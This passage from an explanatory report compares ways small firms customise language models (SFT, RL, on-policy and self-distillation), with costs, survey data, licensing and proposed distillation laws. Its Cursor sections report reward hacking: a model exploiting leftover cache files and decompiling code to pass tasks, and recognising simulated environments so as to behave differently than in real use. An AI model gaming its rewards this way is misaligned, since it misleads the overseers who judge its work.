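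A small firm would have trouble even detecting improvements of this size. Suppose 10% of the support firm's customers write again within two weeks, and a new model reduces that share by 3%, to 9.7%. The firm would need about 158,000 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 1,000 conversations a day across both models, that would take more than ten months. Testing a model trained with SFT would take just as long, but SFT doesn't need this measurement to produce each update.

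Live use also conflicts with GRPO's need for several attempts at the same case, because a customer sees only one reply. Researchers have proposed several ways around this:

- *CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that trains continually on single rollouts from deployment.
- *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) has the agent make further attempts at a task in its free time, after the user has given feedback on the first and moved on.
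- *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) does without rewards. It argues that building a reward for every new deployment is impractical, and learns from the text that an environment returns, such as error messages.

### Qwen3's comparison

The tenfold saving of OPD over RL that Lu cites comes from *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Alibaba's Qwen team took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on its teachers' text, then improved it in two separate ways, with RL and with OPD. Both used only mathematics and coding prompts:

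| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 42.8% | 92.4% | 42.0% | 55.6% | – |
| RL | 67.6% | 55.5% | 94.8% | 52.9% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| OPD | 74.4% | 65.5% | 97.0% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

OPD did better than RL on every test, including AIME 2024. With 64 attempts at each problem, the starting model solved as many problems as the RL model on each year's AIME, and the OPD model solved one more.

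The 1,800 GPU-hours exclude the teachers' own training. The Qwen team's teachers were Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, and its flagship models went through two stages of RL. The first stage used 3,995 problems with verifiers and raised the larger teacher's AIME 2024 score from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 updates. The second covered more than 20 kinds of task, each with its own scoring rules.

Whether distillation saves computing time overall depends on how many students share a teacher. Let T be the GPU-hours of RL that went into the teacher, and suppose that each of n students costs as much to train as the 8-billion-parameter model did. Distillation then costs T + 1,800n in total, and separate RL runs cost 17,920n. Distillation is cheaper if

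T < 16,120n

The Qwen team used distillation for six smaller models, so on these assumptions it saved computing time if the teacher's RL took less than about 97,000 GPU-hours. A firm that downloads a finished teacher avoids T and gets the full tenfold saving. But if no existing teacher can do the firm's task, the firm has to train its own specialist, and it may have only one student to distill it into (n = 1). Training a specialist of the student's size with an RL run like Qwen's would take 17,920 GPU-hours before distillation began, so the firm would save computing time by deploying the specialist instead of distilling it.

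The comparison also doesn't show that SFT could replace RL here, because the best-performing method was OPD. The Qwen team didn't test how additional SFT would have affected this model.

### Making RL cheaper

Simulated tasks can reduce the cost of environments and remove the wait for real outcomes. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. To make one kind of task, Cursor removes a feature from a working program and asks the model to rebuild it. The program's existing tests provide the reward, so nobody has to write a new verifier. The support firm could do something similar by hiding the decision in a resolved case and asking the model to reach it again.

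However, the larger supply of tasks brought unexpected reward hacking. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano said that a model can sometimes recognise a simulated environment and behave differently there than in real use. Checking a simulator may therefore be expensive even if the simulator itself is cheap.

Training fewer weights saves memory, so a firm can use fewer or smaller processors. On harder mathematics tests, Morris and colleagues found that adjusting 196 numbers in a 7-billion-parameter model gave 87% of the improvement from training every weight. But small adapters do little to reduce the largest cost, which is generating rollouts. The 30-billion-parameter Cantonese model was trained with LoRA, and rollouts still took 87% of the time.

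Managed services provide the processors and much of the software. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists $100 per hour of training for o4-mini, a model from April 2025, so a four-hour run costs $400. If the firm has an OpenAI model grade the answers, it also pays for the tokens that model uses. OpenAI doesn't charge for progress lost through its own errors, but a firm that chooses a bad reward still pays for the run. According to Microsoft's documentation page *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, Azure automatically pauses a job when training and grading have cost $5,000.

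The startup RunRL charged $80 per hour, according to its *Launch HN* post, for a machine large enough to train most models of up to 14 billion parameters. At that price, the main RL stage for the smaller Cantonese model, which took 53.7 hours on eight GPUs, would cost about $4,300. The same 430 GPU-hours would cost $1,290 at $3 each, less than a third as much, but the difference would pay for only about six days of the engineer's time.

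Larger providers now offer similar services. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announced RL on a range of open-weight models that customers can run without managing machines. According to AI Radar, AWS extended RL to multi-turn tasks in June 2026, charging by the token. Weights & Biases' *W&B Training Pricing* also lists a charge for the tokens in rollouts, while weight updates are free during a preview period. CoreWeave's *Reinforcement learning for agents, from demo to done* advertises costs up to 40% lower than running RL oneself, though this is the vendor's own figure.

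A firm can't count on any one managed RL service lasting. Fireworks, for example, no longer accepts new jobs for its service and directs customers to a training interface where they supply their own rollout code.

RL also remains harder to budget for than SFT. OpenAI charges for SFT by the number of tokens in the dataset, which the firm can count beforehand. It charges for RL by training time, which depends on how long the model reasons about each case and how quickly the grader responds. Each grade can take ten times as long if the grader is a reasoning model.

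## Will smaller firms customise models this way?

A small firm should like being able to work out its SFT bill in advance. The case for replacing RL includes the prediction that, because of this preference, smaller firms will mostly customise models by fine-tuning them on the outputs of several teachers. The prediction will come true only if these firms change a model's weights at all, choose SFT over RL when they do, and use several teachers instead of one.

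Smaller firms that train models will probably choose SFT over RL, but so far they seem unlikely to use several teachers. Most firms that build on language models write prompts and don't change the weights. Those that train usually choose SFT, and the published cases from ordinary firms nearly always involve a single teacher.

### What firms do now

There is no reliable public count of how many firms use each training method. The best evidence comes from interviews and surveys, which mostly reach people who already build with AI.

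*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) provides the closest look, with detailed case studies of 20 deployed AI agents. Fourteen of them ran on off-the-shelf models with no SFT or RL. Five used SFT, three of them only for certain enterprise clients. Another, an agent for scientific discovery, used models trained with RL. Three teams planned to adopt RL later.

Five of the six cases used SFT, which fits the prediction, but six cases are very few. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of SFT among firms that train models could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The figures also don't separate SFT on a teacher's answers from SFT on answers that people wrote.

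The teams that avoided training said that both SFT and RL took a lot of work, and that they would have to pay for the training again with each new version of the underlying model. Two teams said that existing models already met their needs.

Yaron (2026), in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, presented a larger survey, with 1,048 respondents, about 68% of them at organisations with fewer than 100 people. Closed models were almost universal, at 94%. Another 37% used open-weight models as they came, and 17% used open-weight models that their own team had fine-tuned. (Respondents could choose more than one.)

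When Yaron asked about fine-tuning pipelines, 48% of respondents had none, 30% had built one or were building it, 10% had bought one or were buying it, and 12% had one but had thought about switching between building and buying. About half therefore claimed to have a pipeline or to be getting one, three times as many as used a fine-tuned open-weight model. Some of those pipelines must be for closed models, and others are probably unfinished or unused.

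According to Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), which covers the same survey, most respondents change a model's behaviour by updating their prompts. Almost half use retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. In a 2025–2026 survey by DataTalks.Club, 71% used retrieval and 29% used fine-tuning.

The 17% does not show that fine-tuning has collapsed since the 2025 edition of the survey by Amplify Partners, which found that 41% of respondents were fine-tuning. The earlier figure covered any model they used, while the 17% covers only open-weight ones. The two surveys also drew separate samples.

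### What firms can buy

The market for fine-tuning closed models shrank in 2026. OpenAI had recommended fine-tuning as the "tailored option" in a 2025 report for enterprises, according to a blog post by the software company Tessl. It is now closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access in May 2026, and inactive customers lost it in July. The remaining customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

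Models that customers have already tuned keep working only until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI retired o4-mini, the model in its published price list for RL, in October 2026. A firm that had tuned o4-mini could keep its data and grader, but it had to repeat the training on a different model.

Other companies are expanding in the opposite direction. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers both SFT and RL on open-weight models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi. The customer writes the training loop, and Together runs the machines. Thinking Machines and AWS sell comparable services. A firm that trains an open-weight model can keep the result indefinitely, but it has to host the model or pay someone else to do so.

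### One teacher and one language

Together AI's *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B* describes the kind of job that suits distillation. The student, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, answered in Thai when users asked for Lao. It reached 93% of the teacher's score after Together distilled Kimi K3.1 Pro's Lao translation into it, and it kept its ability in Thai.

Those are a vendor's figures for its own service, and reporting the student's score as 93% of the teacher's can overstate how much of the gap training closed. If the student had started at half the teacher's score, for example, it would have closed 86% of the gap. Still, the case has the features that make distillation attractive, since the teacher could already do the task, the student plainly couldn't, and the student was much smaller.

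Collecting the teacher's text is cheap. Together AI's *Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro API* (2026) lists $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If the support firm sent this teacher 10,000 old refund cases, with 2,000 tokens in and 1,000 tokens out for each, it would pay

10,000 × (2,000 × $2 + 1,000 × $10) / 1,000,000 = $140

Three teachers at that price would cost $420, so price alone won't stop a firm from using several. But a small firm would struggle to run such a teacher itself. The related Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs about 3 terabytes of memory just to load, according to Multiverse Computing's *Making Knowledge Distillation Cheap Enough to Run at Scale* (2026). Small firms will therefore mostly buy teachers' answers from a host. Those answers are enough for SFT, but OPD also requires the host to return the teacher's probabilities.

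Very small projects can manage the SFT version. KordAI made *Kord Translate ENTH V2 8B* (2026), a Thai–English translation model, by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B with LoRA on about 8,000 translation pairs from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The training data excluded the teacher's reasoning, so the student learned to translate directly.

### A task no teacher knows

Applied Compute, which trains custom models for enterprises, has had good results with RL but has begun to meet tasks that existing models can't do at all. *Bringing Capabilities in Distribution via Relevance-Masked Self-Distillation* (Feng and Vaid, 2026) gives the examples of private document formats and old programming interfaces that only one company uses. RL gets no signal on these tasks, and sometimes no available teacher is good enough to copy either.

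Their answer is self-distillation with a hint. They tested it on a toy task that stands in for a private format. Qwen3-4B should write "pinapple" instead of "pineapple" when it answers questions about tropical food. The teacher's prompt includes an instruction to use that spelling.

Many of the teacher's grades have nothing to do with the spelling. For example, at the first token of one answer, the teacher rated "Absolutely" higher than "That". Feng and Vaid therefore pick the 20 positions where teacher and student differ most, use a small language model to choose up to five that are relevant to the task, and train only on those. After 300 steps, the improved student becomes the teacher for another 30 steps.

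They compared this with SFT on answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, after replacing the usual spelling with the new one. In an appendix they also tried SFT on Qwen3-4B's own answers, edited in the same way:

| Measure | Before training | SFT on Haiku's answers | SFT on the model's own answers | Filtered self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New spelling at least once | 0% | 70% | 85% | 100% |
| New spelling only | 0% | 67% | 84% | 74% |
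| Fruit kept out of unrelated answers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| School mathematics | 93.3% | 89.5% | 93.0% | 94.0% |
| Competition mathematics | 16.6% | 12.5% | 14.5% | 14.5% |

Without the filter, the final student mentioned the fruit in 35% of answers to questions unrelated to food.

Feng and Vaid's results for training on the model's own answers weaken their case for self-distillation over ordinary SFT. Changing only who wrote the training text removed most of the damage to the model's mathematics, and the resulting model used the new spelling more consistently than the self-distilled one. They call this version a thought experiment because firms can't usually produce such examples, though a find-and-replace was enough for this task. A firm with a private document format might get something similar by putting the format's manual in the prompt and keeping only the outputs that pass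 a format check, which would be SFT with a verifier and no outside teacher. Both this suggestion and the idea that a spelling test predicts how models learn a complicated format are still guesses.

### Cursor chose RL

Cursor is the best-documented firm to have adapted someone else's model mainly with RL. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a coding model built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor first continued pretraining on code, then ran RL in a simulated copy of its own product, rewarding brevity and elegance as well as success.

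Cursor's tasks suit RL because programs come with tests and Cursor's own product determines which tools the model has to use. But a single attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a reward at the end barely reflects a single mistake. For example, if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and goes on to finish the task, Cursor inserts a list of the available tools just before the mistaken call. The model with this reminder then serves as the teacher for that one turn, while RL continues over the whole attempt. Cursor therefore uses self-distillation to fix a weakness of RL, not to replace it.

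Cursor's verifiers needed constant attention. In one task built by deleting a feature from a program, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out a deleted function's signature from it. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a library. Cursor caught these exploits with AI agents that monitored the runs.

The standard version of Composer 2.5 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a quarter of Together's price for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Cursor's default is a faster version that costs six times as much. Few small firms could follow this route, because few have the billions of tokens of live use that Cursor can learn from. Cursor next plans to train a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute, so it is becoming a model developer.

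### Where several teachers appear

The multi-teacher systems that Hugging Face lists for 2026 come from model developers such as DeepSeek, Xiaomi and NVIDIA. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten specialised teachers. *Micius-Flash*, the semiconductor engineering model with four teachers, is closer to customisation for one industry, but its developers trained those teachers themselves. Baseten's medical-notes project and the Lao and Thai projects each used a single outside teacher.

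This could change quickly, because many firms already produce the data they would need. In Yaron's survey, 87% of respondents used more than one model, and 26% ran several models on the same task and compared their outputs. If such a firm keeps the answers and records which one it preferred, it will have a filtered multi-teacher dataset without having set out to build one. The firm would still have to find out whether training on the mixture beats training on the best single teacher's outputs, which it often didn't in the mathematics experiments, and whether it is allowed to train on those answers.

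### Permission to use a teacher

The commercial terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have generally forbidden customers to use outputs to develop competing models. A private model that decides refunds doesn't obviously compete with ChatGPT or Claude, but a firm would be safer getting written permission than relying on its own reading of the contract. Baseten suggests filtering answers from closed models such as GPT-5.1, but the terms may rule that out for some student models.

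Closed providers have also made their models harder to copy. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking" in October 2026, which stops users from extracting the model's reasoning by editing a conversation's history. This hardly affects a firm that wants short refund replies, but a firm that wants to teach a student model long chains of reasoning would do better with an open-weight teacher whose reasoning is visible.

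Open-weight licences are usually more generous, but they vary. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and expressly allowed people to distil it. Alibaba released the open-weight Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 adds a condition that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name. Few small firms would reach those limits. A later version of a model can come with a different licence, so a firm should read the licence for the exact version it uses.

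Lambert thinks strong open-weight teachers remove much of the need to distil from Claude or GPT, and suggests they may be easier to distil from. But the blogger ignacyr (2026), in *being second best in the agi race just got way cheaper*, writes that a White House official accused Moonshot, without offering proof, of distilling its open-weight model Kimi K3 from Claude Fable 5. If the accusation is true, a firm that trains on Kimi's answers may be learning indirectly from Claude.

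### Proposed laws

American lawmakers are mainly concerned with large-scale copying by foreign developers. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that about 24,000 fake accounts had exchanged 16 million messages with Claude. Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), a Chinese news analysis, explains that existing law deals poorly with this because prosecutors can't easily reach people abroad under computer-fraud law, and trade-secret law requires a company to show that particular outputs produced a rival's abilities. The article adds that any new rule would have to distinguish unauthorised copying from ordinary distillation, which is a standard technique.

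Huxiu reported in July that the House of Representatives had passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would use export controls and sanctions against foreign offenders. It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that a separate bill from October would have NIST, the federal standards institute, write that guidance.

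None of this is aimed at a shop that trains a refund model on answers it has paid for, but such a firm could be affected indirectly. Many of the best open-weight teacher and student models are Chinese, and sanctions on their developers could make them difficult to use. Zhou found no such sanctions as of October 2026, and describes American policy as a mix of technical defences, procurement bans and support for domestic competitors. A firm that sells to the government already has to take the procurement bans into account.

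Pressure for more restrictions is growing. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), written with the House Homeland Security Committee and published on 20 November, recommends penalising illicit extraction. It also finds that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative that matches them on price and performance. It attributes their wide use to their cost, near-frontier performance and suitability for customisation. If that is right, a sudden restriction on these models would hurt small firms that customise models more than firms that rent a closed one.

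### Which route suits which firm

The experiments and cases suggest a different starting point for each situation:

| The firm's situation | What to try first |
|---|---|
| A general model does the task well when the rules are in its prompt | No training |
| A teacher does the task well and the firm can check its answers | SFT on filtered answers |
| A teacher does the task well but the firm can't check its answers | OPD, if the teacher's probabilities are available |
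| No teacher can do the task, but written instructions help the model | Self-distillation, or SFT on the model's own checked answers |
| The model sometimes succeeds, no teacher does better, and a reliable verifier exists | RL |

Reliable verifiers are less common than the research literature might suggest. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, coding agents were a rare case in which a compiler and tests could check the work immediately. The mistakes of an AI agent used in insurance became apparent only through lost money or delays in approving patients' care. In Yaron's survey, 61% of respondents evaluated outputs by manual review or "vibe checks", 36% used software tests, and 27% had a set of cases with known answers. A firm without a verifier can't use RL to reward correct answers or filter out its teachers' wrong ones.

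The case for SFT alone is weaker for long tasks with many tool calls, though the results on shopping, household tasks and customer service were mixed. For tasks as long as Cursor's coding sessions, a firm probably needs to train on the model's own attempts.

Frequent updates can favour either method, depending on what changes. When a better base model appears, a firm can rerun SFT on its old dataset in hours, while an RL run has to generate all its attempts again. But if the support firm shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, every stored answer that relied on the old period becomes wrong, while the RL verifier needs only one number changed. Rules that change often are best left in the prompt, with the model trained to apply whatever rules appear there.

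The support firm has thousands of old refund cases with known decisions, and a large open-weight model gets most of them right when given the rules. If the firm decides to train, it should start with SFT on the correct answers from this teacher model. For a few dollars, it can try a second teacher on the cases the first got wrong, and keep the second teacher only if the student improves on held-out cases. It has little reason to run RL unless the student still gets some cases right only some of the time.

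The other firm makes factory equipment that customers program in a language found nowhere on the public web. It wants an agent that writes these programs, compiles them and tests them in a simulator. Suppose three general models each complete 2% of its tasks on a single attempt. Even if their successes were unrelated, pooling their correct outputs would cover only about 6% of the tasks, so combining several weak teachers wouldn't produce a good one.

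But this firm's compiler and simulator make an excellent verifier. It could put the language manual in the prompt and see whether its model improves. If the model then succeeded 15% of the time, self-distillation might make some of that improvement permanent. At that rate, about 93% of GRPO's groups of 16 attempts would contain both successes and failures, which would give RL a training signal. This firm should expect to end up paying for RL.

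There are probably many more firms like the first than like the second, which supports the prediction that SFT will be more common than RL. However, the first firm also has the least need to train anything, and this counts against the wider prediction.

### Might general models make customisation unnecessary?

The main rival forecast is that firms will simply deploy a teacher that already does their task well. Tessl's blog post gives a version of this forecast, in which better frontier models reduce the need for fine-tuning. OpenAI's withdrawal fits the forecast, though a provider might also close a fine-tuning platform because demand was low or because private versions of its models were awkward to serve.

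Running a small model instead of the teacher would save the support firm little money, although lower running costs are the usual reason given for using one. Suppose each of the firm's 1,000 daily conversations takes 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. At Together's price for Kimi K3.1 Pro, each conversation costs 1.1 cents, and a year of them costs about $4,000. Even a student that cost nothing to run would save less in a year than one month of an engineer's pay, which we assumed earlier to be $15,000.

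More generally, let n be the number of conversations in a year, s the saving on each one, F the cost of one round of training and u the number of rounds per year. Training pays for itself through cheaper running only if

n × s > u × F

If s is 1.1 cents, F is $15,000 and there are two rounds a year, n has to exceed 2.7 million conversations a year, or about 7,500 a day.

Accuracy matters far more than the price of tokens. If a wrong refund decision costs the support firm $40 on average, one extra mistake in every 100 decisions costs it an average of 40 cents per conversation, or $146,000 a year. The firm could save $4,000 a year on tokens. A student trained on a teacher's answers is usually slightly less accurate than the teacher, so using one could lose the firm much more money than it saves.

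Webb (2025), in *Small Fine-tuned Models are All You Need*, argues that small models can beat larger ones on accuracy too. Webb works for Oumi, which sells customisation, and relies on a 2024 study in which researchers fine-tuned ten models with fewer than 8 billion parameters on 31 tasks. Six of the ten beat GPT-4 on average, though they did less well against it in coding and mathematics. Both small and large models have improved a great deal since, so the result is weak evidence about today's gap. Webb also reports that Oumi's partners had struggled with development because it took longer and cost more than using a model off the shelf. Oumi says its software cuts the work from months to hours. If that holds more widely, F falls and many more firms have a reason to train.

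Firms will still have several reasons to customise models even if general models keep improving. Voice agents have to answer at the speed of conversation, and *Measuring Agents in Production* reports that three of the four teams with strict time limits had changed their model's weights. Lu points out that a firm can run a small model on its own machines for privacy or security. Firms that use models heavily also have bills large enough to be worth cutting. Finally, a general model won't have been trained on a firm's private programming language, though it may learn enough from a manual in its prompt. Better in-context learning could therefore reduce the need for customisation even in that case, but it would also make the model a better teacher of itself.

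### A forecast to the end of 2028

The likeliest outcome is that SFT becomes the usual way for small firms to change a model's weights, but that most of them never do it. Some rough odds for firms with fewer than 100 people that build products on language models:

- There is about an 80% chance that most of them will still use no model they have trained themselves. Prompting is easier, and it benefits from every new general model without more work.
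- Among those that do train, there is about an 85% chance that more will use SFT or distillation without RL than will use RL. Cheap managed RL is the main threat to this, especially for coding and other work that a program can check.
- There is only about a 25% chance that most firms training on teachers' text will deliberately combine several teachers in one run. A single good teacher is simpler, and the evidence for mixing outside teachers is uneven.

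Some of these judgements should become testable before then:

- **Yaron's survey could repeat its question about fine-tuned open-weight models.** A rise from 17% to 30% or more would suggest that small firms are taking up customisation after all. A fall below 10% would favour the rival forecast.
- **Training services could publish how many of their customers run SFT, OPD and RL.** If RL outnumbers SFT among small customers, cost and difficulty were weaker obstacles than they looked.
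- **Ordinary firms could publish comparisons on their own tasks.** The useful test would set a general model with a good prompt against students trained on one teacher, on several teachers and with RL. Repeated wins of more than a point or two for several teachers would be good evidence for the original prediction, which so far has almost none from deployed products.
- **Firms with tuned models will have to decide what to do when a better base model arrives.** If they retrain, customisation is worth its upkeep. If they let the tuned model lapse and go back to prompting, it was a stopgap.
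- **Congress or the White House could restrict Chinese open-weight models.** A broad restriction would take away many of the teachers and students that make this route cheap, and fine-tuning could then stall for reasons that have nothing to do with how well it works.
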